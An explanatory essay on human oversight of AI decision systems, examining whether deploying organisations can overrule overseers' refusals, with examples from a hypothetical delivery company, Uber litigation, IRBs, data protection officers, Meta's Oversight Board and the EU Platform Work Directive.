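# Human oversight of AI that the deploying organisation cannot overrule

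## What human oversight means, and the two kinds of override

Human oversight of an AI system means having people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Examples include a senior radiologist who audits the output of a scan-reading program and a clerk who must sign before a benefits program can cut someone's payments. Governments have started to require this by law. The best-known rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. The EU has postponed the first of the duties for those systems until December 2027, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) records. Few such rules settle what happens when the person says no and the organisation running the system wants to go ahead anyway.

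*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of oversight, developed at a multidisciplinary seminar. Somebody has to deliberately appoint the overseers, train them and fit them into the organisation. The overseers monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. By this definition, oversight works if it makes harms rarer and milder, so appointing an overseer is not enough.

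The *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it to others. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Both terms come from the AI Act. A hospital that buys a scan-reading program is a deployer, and the firm that built it is the provider. The *overseer* is the person or body whose job is to watch the system or decide whether its output may take effect. Overseers usually work for the deployer, which sets their hours, targets and pay.

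### Gates and switches

People in the field often describe an overseer as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they don't always mean the same thing by these terms. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose distinguishing them by the overseer's causal role. A person is in the loop when the process cannot produce a decision without them. Baum and Laux call this person a gate. A person on the loop is a switch, because the system runs by default and the person can stop it or change its output. An on-the-loop system therefore keeps making decisions when its overseer is out sick, whereas an in-the-loop system makes none.

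The two are easy to confuse. On a well-known scale of automation levels published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. If the human doesn't respond, the computer acts only at level 6. A person on the loop who watches live can stop the current decision, whereas one who reads the logs afterwards can only change later decisions. One person can also hold both roles, as in Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects.

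A gate often protects people no better than a switch, partly because reviewers may approve outputs without properly checking them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Rubber-stamping* is approving outputs as a formality, without independent judgement. A reviewer who doesn't trust the machine at all may still rubber-stamp its outputs, simply to clear a queue. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models, warns that in-the-loop review becomes ceremonial sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or when the output reads fluently. European data protection authorities hold in their guidelines that a human's involvement must be more than "just a token gesture" (quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025).

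Baum and Laux go further. Somebody who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is in the loop, they argue, and is still not an overseer. (They in fact reserve the word "overseer" for people on the loop. Everyday usage is looser, and counts anyone whose job is to check the outputs.)

### The delivery company

A hypothetical but ordinary delivery company in the EU has a yearly turnover of 2 billion euros. It uses an AI system, bought from a provider, that makes 600 recommendations a week to dismiss or suspend a courier. One of five reviewers must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. Split evenly, that is 120 files per reviewer per week, or 20 minutes a file in a 40-hour week with no meetings or breaks. The reviewers' manager can reassign them to other work and reverse their refusals.

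Uber ran a similar process, and drivers sued it in Amsterdam under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts significant decisions made by software alone. Uber answered that its software only raised a fraud signal, and that two employees of a specialised team had to agree before it closed a driver's account. The District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to a law firm's summary, De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers whose accounts were at issue. According to another firm's account, BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome. The judges also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. They found the human reviews little more than a "purely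 symbolic act", in the English translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer. The fourth driver had had a personal interview, which the judges thought made real human intervention plausible enough.

That dispute was about whether the employees had exercised any judgment or only rubber-stamped. A different problem arises when a reviewer examines a file carefully and refuses to approve it.

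### Overriding the machine, overruling the person

The phrase "human override" is used for two different relations. An overseer *overrides* the machine by rejecting, reversing or stopping its output, and an organisation *overrules* the overseer by going ahead despite the refusal. Overriding is fairly easy to test by giving a reviewer a bad recommendation and checking whether the reject button works. Testing whether the organisation can overrule the overseer means waiting for a refusal that management dislikes and seeing whether it stands.

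Suppose that on a Monday the delivery company's system recommends dismissing a courier for fraud because he marked eleven parcels as delivered while his phone's location was two streets away. The reviewer opens the file and notices that all eleven went to the same pair of tower blocks, where satellite positioning is poor, and that no customer has complained. She rejects the recommendation, and the courier keeps his job. This is close to the best an override can be, because she had the information and the time, and the override control worked. She used the power that the AI Act is meant to give overseers, described in the European Commission's *Article 14* text as the ability to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

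The courier can still be out of work by the end of the month, in any of these ways:

- The manager reverses the refusal. This takes one click, and the company can truthfully tell the courier that a human being reviewed his case.
- The manager moves the reviewer to another team. Her files, this one included, go to a colleague who gets the same recommendation and may never see her reasons. If the colleague approves it, the record contains no overruling at all, just a staffing change and an approval.
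- The system recommends the same dismissal again the following week, from the same location data. Her refusal stopped one output. It does nothing to the next one, and somebody else may be on shift.
- A director dismisses the courier by ordinary letter, on the director's own authority. Officially the AI system played no part, so there is no output for anybody to review.

Asking again is more powerful than it looks. Say the evidence is so thin that each of the five reviewers would refuse the dismissal with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If the company can put the file to all five in turn and needs only one approval, the courier survives with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A dismissal that any given reviewer would probably reject then goes through two times in three, and nobody has formally overruled anybody. (Real reviewers would not be independent, since they share training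 and habits, so the true figure would differ. The direction would not.)

The company can also lose a refusal before it is made, because a reviewer who has watched all this happen to a colleague may just approve the next file. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, calls it a flawed assumption that operators always have the authority to decide. Some hold back because they fear the consequences, especially if the system later turns out to have been right.

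So the delivery company passes the first test and fails the second. This is hard to see from outside because a human is involved throughout the process. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers gig work that a company organises through an app, illustrates the difficulty. It requires that "a human being" take any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account, but it doesn't specify which human being, so the manager qualifies.

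Baum and Laux's definition is stricter than the delivery company's paperwork. They count a person as in the loop only if *no* path leads to a decision without that person's contribution. Because a manager at the company can overrule the reviewer and approve a decision, the reviewer was never in the loop by this definition. A decision needs approval from either the reviewer or the manager.

### Overruling in practice

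Public employment offices in Poland used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Client advisers had formal authority to change the category. The EDPS reports that in some offices, local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes because they feared scrutiny from higher up. The advisers also had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, so the managers were not the only reason their oversight was weak. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, likewise identifies organisational factors alongside others related to policy, professionalism and the technology. But unlike a heavy workload, a ban on overrides can't be fixed with more staff or better training.

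In the United States, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a risk-assessment tool to help decide whom to detain, and they could depart from its recommendation. In 2017 the agency changed the tool so that it never recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* uses the suddenness of the change to isolate its effect, and reports that releases fell by about half, from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. It also reports that officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now recommended detention much more often, and that their supervisors counteracted even that slight increase.

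The same article describes the new setting as a policy decision that the agency carried out through software. If that is right, an officer who overrode the tool was also disagreeing with her employer. This is probably common, because deployers choose and adjust their systems to get the results they want. A reviewer who rejects an output will often be rejecting something management hoped for, and whether her refusal stands will depend little on the machine's error rate. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes a related point about what it calls "fictional human oversight", where a reviewer is present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. It attributes the problem to how organisations exercise control as well as to human psychology.

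Overruling a reviewer can still be justified, because reviewers make mistakes. The reviewer at the delivery company might have misread the map, and if she wrongly keeps on a courier who is stealing parcels, customers suffer. The company is also responsible for the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that under European and Indian data protection law, the organisation remains accountable however many approvals its reviewer has given. One could reasonably conclude that whoever is responsible should make the final decision.

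If the company can overrule the reviewer, she is an adviser, and the company shouldn't present her as a check on itself. If it does, she may be blamed for failures she had no power to prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* borrows M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person whose place in the process is to absorb responsibility for a failure, the way the front of a car absorbs a crash. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, where overseers have the responsibility but lack the agency to prevent harm. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein argues that rules requiring a human overseer work as a managerial tool, which organisations use to balance compliance and efficiency and to distribute liability.

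### Releasing a model

The question also arises for an AI developer deciding whether to release a new model. Under the AI Act, a developer that releases a model to others is its provider, and is a deployer only where it uses the model itself. It counts as a deployer here too, because it decides whether the model is released, much as a deployer decides whether an output takes effect. The people who review the model's safety before release are its overseers. If they test the model, conclude that it is too dangerous to release, and refuse to approve it, they are hardly overriding a machine, because a model does not release itself. The pressure to go ahead comes from colleagues with a launch date. This leaves the second relation on its own, and the safety review is only advisory if the chief executive can release the model anyway.

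A wrong decision may also be harder to reverse. The delivery company can reinstate a courier it dismissed by mistake and pay him for the lost weeks, but a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot get the copies back.

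## From advice to veto: how binding an overseer's decision can be

A chief executive who wants to release a model over the safety team's objection may be free to do so the same afternoon, or may first have to write down the reasons, wait a month, or win a vote of the directors. Under any of these arrangements, the company could truthfully claim that its safety team oversees releases. One way to compare them is by what happens when the overseer refuses and the organisation wants to go ahead anyway. The answers fall roughly into five steps, illustrated here with the courier whose dismissal the delivery company's reviewer refused.

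| Step | After the overseer's no, the organisation ... | At the delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | can go ahead at once | The manager reads the reviewer's note and dismisses the courier |
| 2. Follow or explain | can go ahead once it has given its reasons in writing | The manager first writes down why the eleven parcels still look like fraud |
| 3. Delay | can go ahead when a set period has run out | The dismissal waits 30 days |
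| 4. Reversible approval right | can go ahead only if a higher body inside it reverses the refusal | The dismissal needs a vote of the directors |
| 5. Non-overridable refusal | cannot go ahead | The courier keeps his job |

Non-binding advice can still change minds, and it is often all that an organisation wants from a specialist. But a manager can ignore it without consequence. A duty to follow the advice or explain why not makes ignoring it riskier, because the manager has to sign a reason that a court or a journalist may later read. If nobody outside the company ever sees the explanation, the duty adds little to non-binding advice.

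How useful a power to delay is depends on what people can do in that time. In 30 days, the courier can find a lawyer, or customers in the tower blocks can confirm that their parcels arrived. If he doesn't know about the dispute, the 30 days pass with nothing done. A delay can also work as a refusal if the action loses its value over time, or if the overseer can hold it up until satisfied, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can with a model release.

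On paper, the reviewer at the delivery company has a reversible approval right. But the manager who can reverse her refusal is also the person who wants the dismissal, so her refusal is about as binding as advice. It would be far more binding if it could be reversed only by the directors, in a recorded vote, after hearing from her. The order of the steps is therefore approximate. A six-month delay may protect the courier better than a refusal that the manager can reverse the same day.

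### Why a power to stop is easier to make absolute

An absolute power to refuse is much easier to grant than an absolute power to give orders, because an organisation can usually comply with a refusal by doing nothing. Suppose instead that the reviewer could order the delivery company to fix the system so that it stops mistaking tower blocks for fraud. The company bought the system from a provider and may have no way to retrain it, so a rule that made her order absolute could demand something the company can't do. Whoever drafts such a rule will probably add an exception for orders that aren't feasible, and the company will usually decide which those are.

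Refusals also can't contradict one another. If a safety reviewer and a privacy reviewer both refuse a new feature, the company can obey both by leaving it out. But if the safety reviewer could order the company to keep its couriers' location records as evidence, and the privacy reviewer could order it to delete them, the company could not obey both. Somebody would have to decide which order to follow, and that person could overrule one of the reviewers.

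It is also easier to catch an organisation defying a refusal, because a single dismissal letter proves that the company went ahead. Half-hearted compliance with an order to improve the software might take years to expose.

The line between stopping an action and ordering one is not always clear. An overseer who refuses a dismissal obliges the company to keep paying a wage. Doing nothing is also sometimes dangerous. A self-driving car on a motorway can't safely do nothing, and an overseer who halts a benefits program may leave people without money, which is one reason that rules contain emergency exceptions. Adding more absolute vetoes also blocks more good proposals. If three reviewers each hold one, and each wrongly rejects one good proposal in ten, independently of the others, then only 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of good proposals survive, and nobody inside the organisation can reinstate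 the rest.

### Non-overridable at which level?

Suppose the delivery company adopts a staff rule that nobody may reverse a reviewer's refusal, and its engineers delete the manager's reverse button. On Monday the reviewer refuses to approve a courier's dismissal, and the refusal stands. On Tuesday the manager replaces her with somebody more agreeable, and on Wednesday the directors repeal the rule. Nobody has overruled Monday's decision, but the next request to dismiss the courier will be approved.

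The organisation could not overrule the reviewer's refusal in an individual case, but it could replace the reviewer or change the rule. A courier learns very little from being told that oversight is "non-overridable" unless told whether that covers the decision, the reviewer or the rule.

Any rule that makes an overseer's decision binding can itself be changed, even if it is protected by a contract, which can be amended, or a statute, which a parliament can repeal. This is probably how it should be, since otherwise nobody could repair a badly designed rule. For a deployer, the practical test is whether it can change the rule alone. Needing an outsider's consent, or having to wait for a legislature, constrains a company in a way that its own staff handbook doesn't.

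Three existing institutions combine the levels in different ways. Only one deals much with AI, but all three have written rules on how binding an overseer's refusal is.

### Research ethics boards

In the United States, federally supported research on people generally needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks to participants. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* (45 CFR 46.112) allows officials of the organisation doing the research to review and disapprove a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve a study "if it has not been approved by an IRB". The eCFR's *Review by institution*, from the online edition of the code, has nearly identical wording for research under the food and drug rules.

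A study therefore needs approval from both the IRB and the institution's management. A hospital director can cancel an approved drug trial as too risky or too expensive, but a director who thinks the IRB was too cautious can only try to persuade it. The IRB's power to stop a study is absolute, but it cannot make anyone carry one out.

The wording also blocks a study that the IRB has not refused but has yet to approve, for example because it is still deliberating. The part of the Code of Federal Regulations that contains this rule, *Protection Of Human Subjects*, also provides for suspending or terminating approval already given.

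An IRB's refusal belongs on the top step at the level of the single decision. It is also strong at the level of the rule, because a university can't amend federal regulations. But the rule requires the approval of "an IRB", and its two sentences don't stop an institution from taking a rejected study to a second committee. The delivery company could likewise send one file to five reviewers in turn. Those sentences also don't protect the committee's members, whom institutions commonly appoint themselves, so a university that finds its IRB too strict may be able to fill the next vacancy with someone more lenient.

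### The data protection officer

The GDPR requires public bodies, and companies whose core business involves monitoring people regularly on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The delivery company, which tracks its couriers by phone, would probably need one. The officer can be an employee or work under a service contract, according to a provision quoted in the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023).

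Article 38 of the GDPR gives the data protection officer protections that the company's reviewers lack. The company must involve the officer, in good time, in every issue that concerns personal data, and must provide resources and access to the data. It may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

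Those tasks, listed in Article 39, are to inform and advise the organisation, monitor its compliance, advise on impact assessments when asked, and deal with the supervisory authority. Neither article lets the officer block anything or requires the organisation to get the officer's approval before going ahead.

On the five-step scale, what the officer gives is advice. If the officer tells the delivery company's directors that they can't lawfully dismiss couriers based on location data, the directors have to listen, but they can then go ahead. If the officer is right, a regulator or a court may punish the company, and the officer's contact with the regulator may make that more likely. But the punishment would be for breaking the GDPR, which the company would have done whether or not it had asked the officer.

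The GDPR's officer has considerable security but no power to refuse, whereas an IRB can issue a binding refusal under a rule that does nothing for its members' security. The officer's position is good evidence that independence doesn't make an overseer's decisions binding, though people who design oversight sometimes treat independence as sufficient. A company can genuinely protect its overseer from retaliation while keeping every decision for itself.

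Article 38 forbids dismissing the officer "for performing his tasks", but its wording does not forbid dismissal on other grounds, such as a reorganisation. An officer dismissed on such grounds may have to show what the real reason was.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. The Board took its first cases in 2020, and many of the decisions it examines began with automated systems. It belongs on two steps of the scale because its rulings on individual posts bind Meta but its policy recommendations do not.

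Before the Oversight Board existed, Mark Zuckerberg promised that its rulings would be binding no matter who at the company disagreed (Engadget, 2019). The Board's charter includes that commitment, except where complying could violate the law (Oversight Board, 2023). Its bylaws give Meta seven days to take down or restore the post (Oversight Board, 2025). The Board has issued more than 200 of these rulings (Tolomia, 2026), and it reports in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, that Meta has kept its promise to honour them. The Board has an interest in appearing effective, but it would also have been among the first to complain about a breach.

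The bylaws also show how an order to act can be weakened in ways that a refusal need not be. When a ruling requires Meta to restore a post or leave it up, Meta's lawyers first check whether the law obliges the company to block it. There is no matching check for rulings that take a post down. The Board's power over a single post is still close to absolute. Meta also has to look for identical posts in a parallel context, but it has to act on those only if it determines that it has the technical and operational capacity.

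Meta must respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it may decline them. This is the follow-or-explain step. Meta and the Board each publish a figure for how Meta has responded, though neither is the share of recommendations that Meta has carried out. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company reported that it had committed to implementing, "or exploring the feasibility of implementing", 80 percent of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a figure of 74 percent of 317, which includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta reports as work it already does. According to the Board's full report for 2024, its method requires Meta to prove implementation, so its count is stricter about finished work.

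A finer count is possible from Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026), a running table last updated on 7 August 2026. It lists 24 recommendations that Meta had answered since the start of the year:

| Meta's answer | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Implementing in full | 4 |
| Implementing in part | 11 |
| Assessing feasibility | 3 |
| Work Meta already does | 4 |
| No further action | 2 |

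By the measure behind Meta's 80 percent, 18 of these 24 (75 percent) count as commitments. Meta had completed three of them, one in full and two in part, though some were only weeks old, so this number should rise. Meta rarely refuses outright. Far more often, it agrees with the aim and does some of what the Board asked. It refused two requests, one for a separate content standard for AI-generated material and one for a clearer account of how it decides that a rule-breaking post is newsworthy enough to stay up.

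Meta can also take its time. It has a duty to respond to the Oversight Board's recommendations, but a duty to respond cannot make a company finish carrying them out. In June 2025 Meta answered a recommendation to remove the term "transgenderism" from its policy on hateful conduct. In the August 2026 table, it was still assessing whether deleting the word was feasible. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to develop a way of measuring its election work and to share the relevant metrics. The Oversight Board (2026) complained in October that Meta had yet to establish public metrics showing how effective its enforcement is.

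The binding rulings are also limited because the Board judges posts by Meta's own content policies and values. In January 2025 Meta loosened those policies, dropping, for example, its restriction on calling gay people mentally ill. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board responded with 17 recommendations alongside its rulings on individual cases. It had no power to do more about the policies themselves. The new rules could now allow a post that the Board might have ordered Meta to remove under the old ones, even though Meta hadn't overruled a single decision.

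Meta has given up more control over the Board itself. The trustees who oversee the Board can remove a member for breaching the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees. Meta can amend the part of the bylaws that sets out its own duties if the trust's managers consent. If the amendment would take away an authority the Board already has, two-thirds of the Board's members must also agree. These are serious protections, and few company safety teams have anything similar.

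Meta appoints the trustees of the Oversight Board's trust and decides how much more money to give them, but it can't take back what it has already paid in. In May 2026 it committed funding through 2028, and Tolomia reports that the Board's future after that was still under discussion. Meta therefore can't punish the Board for a ruling by cutting off this year's budget, though it could decline to renew the funding when the commitment expires.

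### Three questions for placing an arrangement

Companies use words like "veto", "sign-off" and "final say" loosely, so these terms are a poor guide to how binding an overseer's decisions are. Three questions are a more reliable guide.

An overseer's power depends partly on whether the organisation can proceed while it waits for a decision. A study that needs approval from an institutional review board can't start until the board gives it, whereas Meta's own decision about a post stays in force until the Oversight Board rules. The Oversight Board has up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90, after which Meta has seven days to comply. The total of 187 days is long enough to cover an entire election campaign, although the review of an expedited case takes at most 30 days. An organisation that can proceed without an answer gains by keeping its overseer busy or badly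 informed, while one that must wait has a reason to supply files promptly and hire enough reviewers.

The next question is who can reverse a refusal. The answer should be an office or a person, and it should include anyone who could approve the same action by another route, such as a colleague on the next shift or a director. If nobody can reverse the refusal, it is on the top step. If only a higher body that had no part in the original plan can reverse it, the overseer has a real but reversible approval right. If the person who wanted the action can reverse the refusal alone, it imposes at most a delay or a duty to explain, and where the rules require neither, it is advice.

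The last question is who can change the rule or remove the overseer, and especially whether the organisation can do either without anyone else's consent. At the delivery company, a dismissal does not go ahead if the reviewer fails to respond, which is a good start. But even if the company stopped the manager from reversing her decisions, her refusals would hold only as long as the manager kept her in the job and the directors kept the rule.

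## What an overseer needs for a refusal to hold

Suppose the delivery company's directors made its reviewers' refusals final and gave up the power to change that rule on their own. A reviewer with four minutes per file would still approve bad dismissals, and one whose manager sets her bonus would probably refuse less and less often. Final authority is only one of the things an overseer needs, and a company can still get the decisions it wants by withholding another, such as enough time to review each file or pay that her manager doesn't control.

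*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for an effective overseer. She has *causal power* if her actions can change the system or its effects, and *epistemic access* if she knows enough about the situation to tell what to do and when. *Self-control* means she can choose a course of action and follow it through, which rules out somebody too exhausted or bored to pay attention. *Fitting intentions* means she wants to do the job properly. On this account, the first three are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome, so a company that deprives its reviewer of power or information can't fairly blame her for what happens.

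Johann Laux, who with Baum drew the distinction between gates and switches, worries more about the overseers themselves, who may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. His model is democratic government, where courts, fixed terms and divided powers give people grounds for trust because they assume that officeholders may abuse it. He calls this "institutionalised distrust" and draws six principles from it, mainly for public bodies:

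- *Justification*: whoever sets up the oversight has to show that the overseers can do the job, preferably by testing them.
- *Periodical mandates*: outside auditors rotate, so that they don't come to depend on one client's repeat business.
- *Collective decisions*: several people decide together, because a group is harder to corrupt. (Laux thinks that two people are too few to judge better than one.)
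- *Limited competence*: no oversight body has unlimited powers, and others with similar expertise can check it.
- *Justiciability and accountability*: people affected by a decision can appeal or sue.
- *Transparency*: the organisation discloses how its oversight works and how well.

Sterz and colleagues ask whether an individual overseer can prevent harm. Laux assumes that the overseer might be careless or compromised, and designs the institution to guard against this. The two accounts point to different conclusions about rotation, which makes auditors harder to capture but, as Laux admits, leaves them less experienced.

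Neither Sterz and colleagues nor Laux focuses on an employer that overrules a good overseer. Sterz and colleagues come closest with their "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. The term fits less well when a manager reverses only the one refusal in fifty that he cares about. Extending Laux's distrust to the deploying organisation gives a longer list of conditions, eight in all, beginning with the authority to refuse.

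### Legal authority

An overseer has the authority to refuse an action if a written rule forbids it without her approval and names everyone who can reverse her decision. The delivery company's rule requires the overseer's approval but doesn't name everyone who can reverse her, which is the usual failure.

The best evidence that reviewers have authority is a refusal that stood even though management openly opposed it. If a company has recorded thousands of refusals and can't produce one like that, either its managers agree with its reviewers unusually often or they can bypass the reviewers' decisions.

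The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights held an inquiry that heard about AI flagging workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee concluded that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). It wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

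Crick, a government chief scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, says the reviewer needs genuine permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. He proposes three tests: controllability, authority and contestability. He warns that unless an arrangement passes all three, a human in the loop can hide that the organisation has in effect delegated the decision to the machine.

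Contestability requires that the person affected by a decision knows AI played a part, understands enough to challenge the decision and has somewhere effective to take the challenge. Laux's justiciability principle is similar, but none of the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues covers this. Contestability can also deter a company from overruling a reviewer. If the courier can find out that a reviewer refused to approve his dismissal, and can show her reasons to a tribunal, reversing her decision becomes much riskier for the company.

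The committee also recommended an AI Bill and a new regulator. The government's deadline to respond has passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

Taking away an overseer's authority may also affect how she sees the rest of her job. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link to the crash. The finding is about perceptions, not performance, but a reviewer who expects her manager to reverse her decision has little reason to investigate carefully.

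### Information and competence

To save the courier's job, the reviewer needed the eleven delivery addresses, his phone's location and the complaints file. She also needed to know that satellite positioning, one of the system's inputs, is poor around tower blocks. A screen showing only a fraud score of 91 out of 100 would have given her no basis for disagreeing. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) of the AI Act covers interpreting a system's output correctly but doesn't mention its input.

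Whoever puts the file together has a lot of control over the decision. If the manager who wants the dismissal also picks the documents, the reviewer can judge them perfectly and still reach the wrong decision. An organisation meets the information condition if the reviewer can fetch the underlying data herself, without asking anyone with a stake in the answer, and can see how often the system has been wrong in similar cases.

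The organisation should tell the overseer about known faults, because she may not notice them. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a trial in which 48 physicians used an AI that steadily got worse. Only 37.5 percent of them said it had declined, even when researchers asked them directly.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it mostly works through the other conditions, since a competent person finds out what she needs to know and uses her powers well. Competence still belongs on a list for organisations, because the organisation picks the overseer and can pick someone incompetent, on purpose or to save money. Competence also has at least two parts, as a reviewer may understand delivery work thoroughly but know nothing about how the fraud model uses location data, or the other way round.

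Training certificates are weak evidence of competence. A better test is whether reviewers catch errors planted in their files. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that practice on faulty outputs helps people spot real errors later.

Competence can conflict with independence. The people who best understand a new AI model are often those who built it, so a developer that wants a competent safety reviewer may have to choose between a colleague of the people under review and an outsider who needs months to learn the system.

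### Time

Each of the delivery company's five reviewers has 35 hours left in a 40-hour week after five hours of breaks and meetings. Together they have 175 hours for 600 files, or 17.5 minutes per file.

Suppose a proper review takes 45 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the location data, check the addresses and perhaps phone the courier. The 600 files then take 450 hours. At 35 hours per reviewer, the company needs 13 reviewers.

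| Reviewers at work | Proper reviews per week | Files left over |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 233 | 367 |
| 12 | 560 | 40 |
| 13 | 606 | 0 |

Thirteen reviewers is the minimum, since 40 files go unreviewed when one of them is on holiday. If 15 percent of reviewers are away on average, the company needs 16.

The company could instead have its system make fewer recommendations. Five reviewers can properly handle 233 a week, so the company could raise the fraud score at which the system recommends a dismissal until they receive only that many. It could also afford to hire eight more reviewers. Assuming each costs 60,000 euros a year, they would cost 480,000 euros in total, or 0.024 percent of the company's turnover of 2 billion.

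Outsiders can easily divide reviewers' hours by the number of files, and this is a good first check on any claim of human review, but it can only reveal a shortage of time. A reviewer with 45 minutes per file may still click "approve" after two minutes, and detecting this takes the kind of testing that regulators and auditors do.

### Independence in pay, appointment and dismissal

A reviewer is independent if nobody who wants her approval can appoint her, remove her or decide her pay. The crudest way for a company to violate this is to dismiss her. It can also pay a bonus per closed file, which rewards approval when refusals take longer to write up, or hire reviewers on six-month contracts and renew those who readily approve.

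Giving one person two jobs can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who has to invite only the best candidates to interview while overseeing the hiring software for unfairness. If she can only correct the unfairness by inviting people who look weaker on paper, the two jobs conflict. They also warn that an overseer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may let a bad output pass. Requiring the same report for approvals would remove this bias towards approving, but would take more time.

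Contracts show part of this, such as who can end a reviewer's employment and on what grounds. An outsider could also compare reviewers' careers. If the reviewers with the most refusals leave the team sooner than the others, or never get promoted, the company needs a good explanation.

Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), better known as the Platform Work Directive, requires digital labour platforms to employ enough people to oversee effectively the decisions that their automated systems take or support. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority for the job, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss them, discipline them or otherwise treat them badly for doing that job.

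Article 10 also requires the platform to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how these decisions affect workers. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, it must act to prevent such decisions in future, where appropriate by changing the system or stopping its use. Article 11 entitles the courier to an explanation, a contact person to discuss the decision with, and written reasons no later than the day a dismissal takes effect. He can also ask for a review, and the platform must respond within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate him.

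This is more than the GDPR gives a data protection officer, who has similar job security but can't override anything. On paper, the directive covers authority, competence, staffing and part of independence. The ban on bad treatment would plausibly cover moving the reviewer to another team in retaliation, though she too might have to show that retaliation was the real reason.

But the directive protects the reviewer better than it protects her refusal. Her authority covers only automated decisions, and Article 10 does not forbid a manager from reversing hers. The "human being" who must take a dismissal decision also does not have to be one of the protected overseers. A company could therefore dismiss the courier despite her refusal, as long as it did not penalise her for it.

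She may not even have this protection yet. A directive obliges member states to pass laws, and until her country does, she generally can't rely on it against a private employer. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three countries that had adopted the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is among the countries tagged on a Hungarian news report, Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026).

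About half of the other 24 were still debating bills, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, and France was drafting one. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) noted in *Employees without Employers*, a month before the deadline, that Germany's upper house had recently called on the government to present a draft. Stawiska also reports that unions fear some countries will use the occasion to weaken their existing labour laws.

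### When silence means stop

If five reviewers do their work properly, 367 files a week go unanswered. If the company's software automatically approves a file after, say, seven days, those 367 couriers lose their jobs or shifts without anyone having reviewed their files. If unanswered files stay blocked, the couriers keep working, and the company bears the consequences of having too few reviewers.

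A default of "stop" only helps if reviewers can resist pressure to work faster, which the company may apply as the queue grows. "Stop" should explicitly mean that the affected person keeps what they have, such as a job or a monthly benefit payment.

This may be the easiest condition to verify. An inspector can submit a test file, ask the reviewers to ignore it, and check on it a month later.

### A technical gate

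A rule against unapproved dismissals relies on people to obey it, whereas a technical gate prevents the software from carrying them out. At the delivery company, the program that deactivates couriers' accounts would work only with a reviewer's sign-off, valid for one courier and one recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls the general idea "action control". Besides limiting which data a system can reach, as access control does, it limits what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do at the moment it acts.

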